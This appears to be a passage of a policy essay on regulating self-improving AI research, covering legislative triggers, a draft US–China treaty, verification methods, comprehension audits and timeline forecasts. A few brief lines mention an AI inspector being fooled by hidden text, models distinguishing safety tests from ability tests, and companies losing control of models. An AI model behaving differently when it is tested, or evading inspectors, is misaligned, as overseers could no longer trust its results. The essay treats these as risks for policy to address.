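| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing, since it only gathers information | Congress, in a later law | Federal tests and figures requested from companies |
| S. 2938 | Signs that superintelligence is likely | Congress, after advice from the Department of Energy | Compulsory federal tests |
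| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | The incident itself |
| Becker's cap and waiting period | A date and the company's size | The legislature, then the emergency services office each quarter | Company reports, with compulsory outside checks from October 2028 |
| Becker's further powers | Regulatory findings | The emergency services office | The same reports |
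| IFP's proposal | A threshold for risky automated research | Government and companies, using CAISI's guidelines | Mostly what companies choose to publish |

Congress is the slowest of these. The emergency services office would be quicker, but because reports are monthly and reviews are quarterly, a jump that just missed one review's data could go unreviewed for almost four months. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles in about that time. The office would then have to make its findings and consider gentler options before using its further powers, and a company could challenge its reasoning in court.

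OpenAI gives its own staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert, and no state office could act that fast. It would be more practical for the office to set the rule and for people inside the company, perhaps including AB 1's embedded evaluators, to apply it within the hour. Quarterly decisions would be enough for slower trends, such as a rising share of research without human review.

Speed also depends on having staff who can understand the evidence. IFP recommends an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI and previously called for 184 staff, a number it now treats as a bare minimum. California's emergency services office mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and Becker has said the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. Without its own experts, the office would have to rely on the companies both to supply the figures and to explain them.

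### Keeping a trigger from being moved

American budget law has a discouraging precedent for such triggers. In 1985 Congress set targets for shrinking the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the government was projected to miss them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove must not determine the cuts. Congress repaired the law in 1987 but also relaxed the targets. Officials avoided some cuts by using optimistic forecasts, and in 1990, with very large cuts approaching, Congress replaced the targets.

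An AI trigger would probably face similar pressure. A limit looks more reasonable when it is far away than when a company with billions of dollars at stake is about to reach it. Google DeepMind dropped the numerical example from its acceleration threshold after seven months, with no legislature involved. Becker's bill would let the office loosen as well as tighten the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

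A number fixed in the statute would be harder to change, even if it turned out to be wrong. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA lasted partly because officials could lower the required containment once tests showed that the danger was small. A legislature could allow changes to a limit but require more to loosen it than to tighten it, such as published evidence, outside review and a delay before the change takes effect. It could also impose the strictest cap on any lab that failed to file a verified report, until the lab filed one. Otherwise, Becker's office would have to prove a danger using records that the lab had not produced.

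None of this can stop a later legislature from repealing the law, a company from moving its research out of California, or a laboratory in another country from going ahead.

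## An international agreement and how compliance could be checked

Only an agreement between states could stop a laboratory abroad from building self-improving AI. Governments rarely accept limits on something valuable unless they can check that their rivals also comply. The most capable models come from the United States and China, so an agreement would need to include at least those two countries. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit research.

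Checking compliance is already partly possible because a data center that can train a frontier model is hard to hide. The small experiments that lead to better algorithms are much easier to hide, and a self-improvement loop could depend heavily on them.

### Two statements and a draft treaty

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. One of the statement's red lines forbids AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. It also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that builds a separate successor.

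Field and colleagues quote the red line without the words "and assistance", and the omission changes its meaning. If approval were enough, a manager could sign off on a year of fully automated research. The full wording also requires a person to take part but sets no minimum, so an engineer who only starts the training run has arguably assisted.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. They didn't have to agree on who would judge whether those conditions had been met, or on how to enforce the ban.

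Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty the next month that deals with enforcement in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and monitor smaller ones above 10^22
- ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training
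- move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to declared sites that inspectors can monitor
- accept inspections of suspicious sites, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

The treaty would limit training to about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at anything like today's scale. The MIRI researchers think the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

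### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people used the opening of the UN General Assembly to ask governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, technology chief executives were also urging the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

The US government opposes giving any international body such a role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An agency with the power to inspect American data centers is therefore very unlikely under this administration, and the remaining option is direct talks with China.

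US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had passed without an official dialogue, although Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start one.

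Expectations were low for the first round of talks between the US and China in September. One consultant thought the two countries might try to agree on what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Later that month Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan points out that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. That difference is probably harmless, but a treaty would need common definitions of much harder terms.

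On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful preparation for an agreement, since two countries can't share a capability threshold without agreeing on how to measure the capability.

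Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and, moments later, only "major" operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but nothing they have announced so far would limit automated AI research.

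### Large training runs and small experiments

How well an agreement could be checked depends on how much hardware the forbidden work needs. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on paper, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, therefore needs

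10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw around 45 megawatts, which is more than 30,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can see the building and its cooling equipment, and the power company knows who the customer is.

An experiment of 10^23 FLOP is a thousand times smaller. That is enough to try out a new training method on a modest model before using it in a large run. The same arithmetic gives very different results for different sizes of work:

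| Work | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run, 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 90 days |
| MIRI's proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days |
| The same ceiling | 16 | 5 years |
| Experiment, 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 | 3 days |
| The same experiment | 16 | 6 months |

The table shows why MIRI set the limit in its draft treaty as low as 16 chips. A laboratory could run about 120 such experiments a year with 1,000 undeclared chips, but only two with 16.

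But a company could also hide an experiment in a data center that everyone knows about. If it had 100,000 chips serving customers, it could set aside 1% of them for three days to run the same experiment, and satellite images would show no change.

### What inspectors could use today

No single method would catch every violation, so most proposals combine several. They differ a lot in how close they are to being usable.

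Counting chips is the compliance check closest to ready, because chipmakers already keep sales records. The IFP report on pacing recommends that the US Commerce Department use such records to build a registry. Even a good registry would leave room for cheating. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and 1% went untracked, those 200,000 chips would be enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

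A chip can also help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require location checks to prevent smuggling. But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, so a registry could list every chip's location correctly and still not show that a foreign company was renting them. IFP reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it rented in Thailand.

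**Inspections of data centers** are already possible. Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and check how much power the site uses. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to inspect data centers on a large scale or shut them down. Companies would object that foreign inspectors might steal their secrets. A visit also mostly shows what hardware is there and reveals little about how it was used before.

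**Power meters.** Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces large, coordinated peaks in power use, while serving customers tends to use less power, and more evenly. A simple meter could therefore help distinguish the two without access to any data. Early evidence suggests this is easy if nobody is trying to hide anything. Power metering is a prototype at best, though, because it is still an open question, according to IFP, whether it would work if a company disguised its training or tampered with the meter.

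**Records of workloads.** A company could log what its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a small random sample to check that the log is accurate. IFP compares this to a tax audit, where the chance of being caught deters people even if nobody examines most receipts. Suppose a company logs its work in one-hour blocks and inspectors rerun 1% of them. To disguise a 90-day training run, the company would have to fake 2,160 blocks, and inspectors would almost certainly rerun at least one. A three-day experiment takes only about 70 blocks, so inspectors would have about a 50% chance of catching it.

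Rerunning a block also shows only that the record is accurate. If a company logged an experiment accurately but mislabeled it as safety research, the rerun would still match. An AI inspector might be able to judge the content. It would examine confidential files, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the company could try to trick it with text hidden in the files. Neither rerunning blocks nor using an AI inspector is a mature method.

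Some chips can already report limited facts about the code they are running. Making them resistant to tampering by a government with physical access would require better protection and probably new hardware. Cryptography can also prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else, but this is still far too slow for frontier models.

**Whistleblowers and intelligence** are both available now, and may be the only ways to learn about work at an undeclared site. A Russian chemist revealed the Soviet Novichok programme, for example. IFP wants American agencies to track computing power abroad as they track nuclear material, using satellites, infrared sensors, supply-chain records and spies. It also supports a federal bill, introduced in May 2025, to protect AI whistleblowers. But American law does little to protect an engineer in China, and automation weakens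 these checks everywhere, because a secret project that once needed 200 researchers might need ten, leaving fewer people who could report it.

IFP's main complaint is that hardly anyone is working on the verification methods that are still immature. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry, led partly by CAISI, that would give researchers test hardware and build a pilot data center where outsiders could verify the work. Teams would also sign mock treaties and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat.

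The contest is a good idea because a method deserves little trust until someone has tried to defeat it. IFP admits that the contest couldn't reproduce the skill of a real intelligence service. It also warns that one possible rule, allowing reinforcement learning only to make a model safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle. If so, better technology won't make it possible to check compliance with a treaty that bans AI research except for permitted purposes.

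### Testing whether people still understand the research

In *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026), Ronald Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the researchers as well as the machines. They argue that human approval, which the Beijing statement requires, is meaningless if the person approving the work doesn't understand it. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task after a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the results. The person could do this without understanding the results.

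A comprehension audit is like the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. Auditors based inside the company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it. Then, at short notice, they call the researchers responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

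At least one person must understand each important part of the work. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because the field lacks that understanding. If the team fails to meet this requirement, the company must stop releasing or using any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

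Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. The drop is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. It suggests that people are reviewing each line less carefully, but it doesn't show whether they have stopped understanding the work.

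Audits don't have to cover every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But a single failure would be hard to interpret. If only 5% of projects would fail, 17 audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time. A regulator would need many more audits to tell a careful company from a careless one.

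The obvious way for staff to cheat is to cram before they are questioned. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice, follow-up questions and a rule that answers must reflect what people understood when they did the work. They also want to protect staff from punishment for a bad result, so that staff have less reason to pretend they understood.

More subtly, a company could give each project a designated explainer whose job is to study what the AI did and pass the audit. This might be within the rules, and it would be better than having nobody who understood the project. But the explainer would probably learn about the work from the AI's summaries. If the AI had left out something important, the explainer could pass the audit without knowing about it, unless the auditors had found it themselves.

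No company has tried a comprehension audit yet, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no binding consequences. That seems sensible, particularly because their grading rules are untested. The audits would be much harder to use between rival states, because auditors must learn a method themselves to judge whether researchers understand it. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese auditors learn how OpenAI trains its models. Each government would probably have to audit its own companies, and the other would have to trust the results.

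### Whether chips or software will matter more

The best argument that states could verify a treaty is that AI depends on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Export controls have already shown that governments can use this dependence. According to IFP, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. The US advantage in computing power that companies can use is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies get computing power through approved sales, smuggling, chips made for front companies and chips rented abroad. Governments could close most of these routes if they wanted to.

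Having few chips would also greatly slow a hidden laboratory. If it had a hundredth of an open laboratory's chips and the same number of human researchers, by Tadepalli's formula it would progress at (1/100)^0.45, or about an eighth, of the open laboratory's pace. If AI running on those chips did all the research, the labour would shrink a hundredfold too, and the pace would fall to a hundredth. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range, but it seems right that having fewer chips would slow research.

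The best argument that verification will fail is that better software makes chips less important. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^23 in a little over six years. IFP thinks the rate may be at least tenfold a year, counting better data and other improvements. At a tenfold rate, the same drop would take three years, after which the work that now fills a 45-megawatt data center would need 1,000 chips for three days, or 16 chips for six months.

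States could respond by lowering the limits each year. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 within two years to remain as strict. Sixteen chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and as the limit kept falling, inspectors would soon have to consider ordinary office computers.

MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. The treaty probably couldn't last without this ban, but inspectors would find it harder to check than any other part. A new algorithm can fit in a short text file, and people can develop it partly on paper. A state could obey every limit on chips while its researchers improved their methods, then leave the treaty and use those methods in its declared data centers.

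The software argument is convincing against a permanent treaty that relies on counting chips, but weaker against one meant to last a few years. Over that period, a hidden laboratory would start far behind, and a large training run would still be hard to conceal. How long such a treaty could work depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, and an agreement that took chips away from researchers would also slow that improvement.

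Nuclear testing is a precedent for banning only what states can detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections, and the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. A treaty that limited large training runs but not small experiments would be a similar compromise, and it would give developers a similar reason to shift their work to experiments that nobody could check.

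## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether acting early pays

The early rules that people followed best mostly required them to give up something few of them wanted. Inspections seem to have mattered less, since the laser protocol has no inspectors but has a better record than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does.

The table compares the main cases. It also includes self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has built, although a group of enthusiasts wrote safety guidelines for them around 2000.

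| Case | What the rule attached to | How much existed | Who could do it | Value given up | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Source of the DNA and type of host | The method, but not the feared organisms | A few laboratories, soon many | Seven months of some research, then extra precautions | Grant conditions and local committees | Held, and loosened as evidence came in |
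| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Expected result of an experiment | A few altered viruses | Specialised virus laboratories | Disputed | Mostly scientists' own reports | Five definitions in twelve years |
| Human cloning in Britain, 1990 | A technique, later a list of permitted embryos | Cloning from embryo cells in some animals | Fertility clinics and laboratories | Very little | Licences and a regulator | Wording failed, ban survived |
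| Heritable genome editing, 1997 | The aim of changing descendants' genes | No practical tool | Any skilled team with access to a clinic | Little so far, perhaps more later | National regulators | At least three births in China |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Purpose | Large stockpiles | Most industrial states | Little for most armies | Declarations and inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
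| Blinding lasers, 1995 | What the weapon was designed to do | Prototypes | A few arms makers | Very little | None | No known use in war |
| Nanomachines, 2000 | Design of the machine | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | None | The machines never came |
| Company AI thresholds, 2023 onwards | A model's ability, or the speed of research | Part of it | A handful of companies | Potentially a great deal | Mostly the companies themselves | One threshold crossed, several loosened |
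| AI laws in Europe, California and New York | Mainly training compute | Part of it | A handful of companies | Little, since they set no limit on automation | Company reports and small offices | Too early to tell |

Recombinant DNA is the most useful case for AI because the rules lasted even though the research was valuable. They let most of the research continue and gave scientists a reason to produce safety evidence, since good evidence led to looser containment requirements. A ban gives people much less reason to help the regulator.

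A poor definition did less damage when few people wanted to exploit it. Britain's cloning law lacked a working definition for a while, and nobody used the gap to produce a cloned baby. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would probably look much harder for gaps. Having few actors doesn't guarantee that a rule will hold, either. One team in Shenzhen broke a near-worldwide consensus on genome editing, and a single laboratory could likewise start a self-improvement loop.

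These patterns are weak evidence. Only the first six cases are old enough to have a meaningful outcome, and the table compares them on five features. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to success would still match all six outcomes, or the opposite of all six, once in 32 times. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (31/32)^5, or about 15%. Choosing the features after learning the outcomes makes such patterns even more likely.

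### Guidelines for machines that never came

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, the machines would have doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. If such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might destroy living things, a scenario that people came to call "grey goo".

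The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop on the danger in 1999 and published guidelines the following year. The institute advised engineers never to build a replicator that could copy itself in a natural environment. A designer could prevent this by making the replicator depend on an artificial fuel, for instance, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought this was far too weak, and argued in a widely read essay in *Wired* in April 2000 that humanity should give up such research altogether.

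In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were physically impossible. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve.

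Meanwhile, companies put much simpler nanoparticles into sunscreens and sports equipment. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, a risk that preparing for grey goo had done little to address.

The guidelines imposed almost no burden, so it hardly matters that nobody needed them. Joy's proposal could have imposed a heavy one, depending on where governments drew the line around "such research". A careful legislator in 2000 had no good way to know that the machines would not be built.

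Nanotechnology is an imperfect comparison for AI, because in 2000 no laboratory had built even a crude version of Drexler's replicator, while AI already does a large part of AI research and people can measure the trend. The nanotechnology case is therefore a better warning against detailed rules for a superintelligence nobody has seen than against rules for automated research.

### The case for acting early

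The argument for early rules has four premises:

1. Self-improving AI could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. The warning could be too short to make a rule in.
3. Once the capability makes money, the people who profit from it will resist regulation.
4. A rule written in advance would prevent enough of the harm to be worth its cost.

If all four are true, legislatures should pass at least some rules before the capability arrives.

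The harm in the first premise can take several forms. IFP lists attackers gaining abilities before defenders can respond, companies losing control of their models, and one company becoming too powerful because its internal models are far ahead of anything the public can use. Some of this harm is reversible, as when a company rebuilds a hacked server. But nobody can recall a virus once it has spread, and a society might find it very hard to take power back from a company with much better AI than anyone else.

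Conitzer describes three different outcomes that people who worry about self-improvement imagine. AI might become much better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems. It might start running factories and robots by itself. Or it might come to think in ways that people can't follow, so that asking for our views would be like asking a dog which country to move to. Better cybersecurity would help with the first outcome but do little about the third. Conitzer doubts that anyone has good grounds to say which is most likely. This uncertainty makes it harder to write a well-aimed early rule, even if it also makes the danger look worse.

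There is decent evidence that warnings can be short. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She gave about a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed 40 hours. By March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, if a specialist's one-year forecast can look out of date in two months, a legislature shouldn't count on a long warning.

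The best evidence that commercial interests become entrenched may be that AI companies have grown more secretive. IFP points out that in 2020 OpenAI released details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and that in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing and data affect a model's abilities. Companies now guard this kind of information, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. But a company's commercial interests don't determine what all of its staff want, and more than 1,300 people at AI companies have asked for the means to slow down.

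Supporters of early rules often leave the fourth premise unstated, although the argument fails without it. Suppose p is the chance that the danger arrives before a late rule could, L is the harm, e is the share of that harm an early rule would prevent, and C is the rule's cost. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C.

If there is a 10% chance of danger and a rule would prevent a fifth of the harm, the rule is worth passing when it costs less than 2% of L, the total harm if the danger is real. If the definition is so poor that the rule prevents only 1% of the harm, the limit drops to 0.1%. A catastrophic L can justify an imperfect rule, provided the rule prevents some of the harm.

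### The case against it

The British cloning law and the gain-of-function rules show that an early definition can miss its target or cover too much. A bad definition can also be hard to remove, because companies and officials organise their work around it.

The benefits lost because of a rule are harder to see than the harms it is meant to prevent. If a rule delays the discovery of a drug by a year, patients don't know they could have had it sooner. These losses matter more for AI research than for cloning or blinding lasers, because better AI could speed up work in many other fields.

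Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. California and New York avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies from most duties. A licensing system for all advanced AI would make the problem harder to avoid.

If one country regulates, a laboratory abroad may simply take the lead. This objection is strongest if governments think the risk of catastrophe is small. Some people at Conitzer's October event called the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Others disagreed. Suppose that going ahead alone is worth 10 to a country and that a catastrophe would cost it 100. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, going ahead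 is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. If the risk is 20%, it is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In that case, they need a way to reassure each other more than they need penalties.

Finally, the capability may not arrive, or may arrive slowly enough for ordinary regulation to keep up. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument most fully in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than building reliable products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. They oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because these would concentrate power and could make society more fragile. They prefer policies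 that help whichever forecast is right, such as better monitoring, incident reporting and stronger defences.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than this theory implied. The theory also has a problem specific to self-improvement, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks does little to delay a loop inside an AI company, which is the first user of the tools it invents. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing code was the easy part, and that experiments and judgement will take longer.

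In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay on where they agreed. They thought that governments should get better at tracking the AI industry and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, but they still disagreed about how likely one was.

Researchers had a separate dispute in 2025 over "evidence-based AI policy". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can become a reason never to act. Tobacco companies had used calls for more research in this way. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so the three researchers wanted the first laws to uncover it. Later that year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Science*, but they too wanted laws that would produce more evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose their safety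 practices and protecting outside researchers.

The two sides were fairly close on disclosure but further apart on whether to limit research before there is strong evidence of harm. Demanding such evidence makes sense for harms that start small, as most harms from faulty products do. It works badly for an irreversible harm, because there might be no conclusive evidence until the harm happens.

### Whether there is time to wait

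A legislature can safely wait for a warning only if it can then put an enforceable rule in place before the capability arrives.

METR's time horizons give a rough way to apply this test. Suppose the warning comes when models can do 16-hour tasks half the time, and the dangerous point comes at 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. Getting from one to the other takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). A legislature would have about 24 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 12 months if each takes 105 days.

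The newest figures imply less time to act. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 167, about a working month, takes about 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months.

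Laws have usually taken longer than that:

| Rule | Start | Enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | Berg letter, July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
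| Becker's bill in California, if it passes | Introduced December 2026 | April 2027 | 4 |

The 12-month figure understates how long California took. Its legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill's introduction, the state took almost two years. The EU's figure slightly overstates how long it took, because the 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models and lawmakers added them later.

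A few months' difference in when a legislature starts can determine whether its law takes effect in time. On the newest trend, models would reach month-long tasks around July 2027. METR first warned in May 2026 that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. If a state had started then and moved at the pace of SB 53, its law would have taken effect about two months before models reached month-long tasks. If it started in November 2026 and moved at the same pace, its law would take effect about four months after.

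But completing month-long software tasks is not the same as self-improvement, and nobody knows what task length would be enough. If the danger began at tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, the task length models can handle would have to double about 5.6 times from 40 hours. That would take 20 months, which is enough time to pass a law at the pace of SB 53 but not at the pace of the RAISE Act.

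The test also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore easier than it looks. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is steadier, but the longest tasks are the hardest to check. In its January version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

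The trend itself seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move the July date about four months earlier or later.

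Several things suggest that legislatures have more time than this:

- A 50% success rate is too low for much real work. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- AI is weaker where success is hard to check. Models tried to design tests for METR's own research, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who welcomed the new tests, said this was no surprise. The best model did come close, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below METR's standard.
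- In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data from inside AI companies, he argues that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate what AI can do on real research tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, if AI has to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives the resulting horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Going from 16 minutes to a working month would take more than nine doublings, or almost three years at METR's pace, and Naam finds that real-world progress is slower than that. This is a strong reason to distrust a precise date. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling in the pace of progress, and AI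 might speed up research a great deal before it can do month-long projects reliably.

Other omitted factors shorten the available time. Companies use their best models before the public sees them, and outside test results take time to appear. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and published them in November. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Warnings may also become less reliable because recent models are getting better at distinguishing safety tests from ability tests, according to researchers at METR. If AI speeds up its own development, the doubling time will shrink. Even after a law takes effect, it needs staff to enforce it.

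Waiting is therefore risky. A legislature that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably have enough time to act if Naam is right about real work, but probably won't if the trend in METR's tests carries over to research.

### Which designs cost least if the forecast is wrong

Since nobody can settle whether self-improvement will stall or accelerate, the ranks below compare each kind of rule under both outcomes. They are rough judgements of the burden a rule imposes plus the harm it fails to prevent, with 1 for the lowest total.

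| Design | If self-improvement stalls | If it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 1: no cost | 7: lawmakers must improvise in a crisis |
| Reporting and whistleblower protection | 2: paperwork and some lost secrecy | 6: officials can see the danger but can't stop it |
| If-then rule with limits already written | 3: little, unless there is a false alarm | 3: limits start quickly if the trigger works |
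| Security and human understanding of research | 4: some slower research, but security is useful anyway | 5: fewer escapes and thefts, but little delay |
| Cap on research computing and a waiting period | 5: slower research for no benefit | 4: perhaps a year gained |
| Moratorium with a condition for ending it | 6: large lost benefits and a lead for rivals | 1: the most time gained, at least at home |
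| Permanent ban on precursors | 7: the same losses, with no planned end | 2: similar delay, but weaker definitions and no way back |

The if-then rule is the only design that ranks in the top three in both columns. It also does well on the timing test, because the slow step, passing the rule, comes before the warning. If a legislature spends 12 months on the rule now, officials might need only a few weeks to apply it after a warning. A legislature that starts after the warning has to fit both steps into the time that remains.

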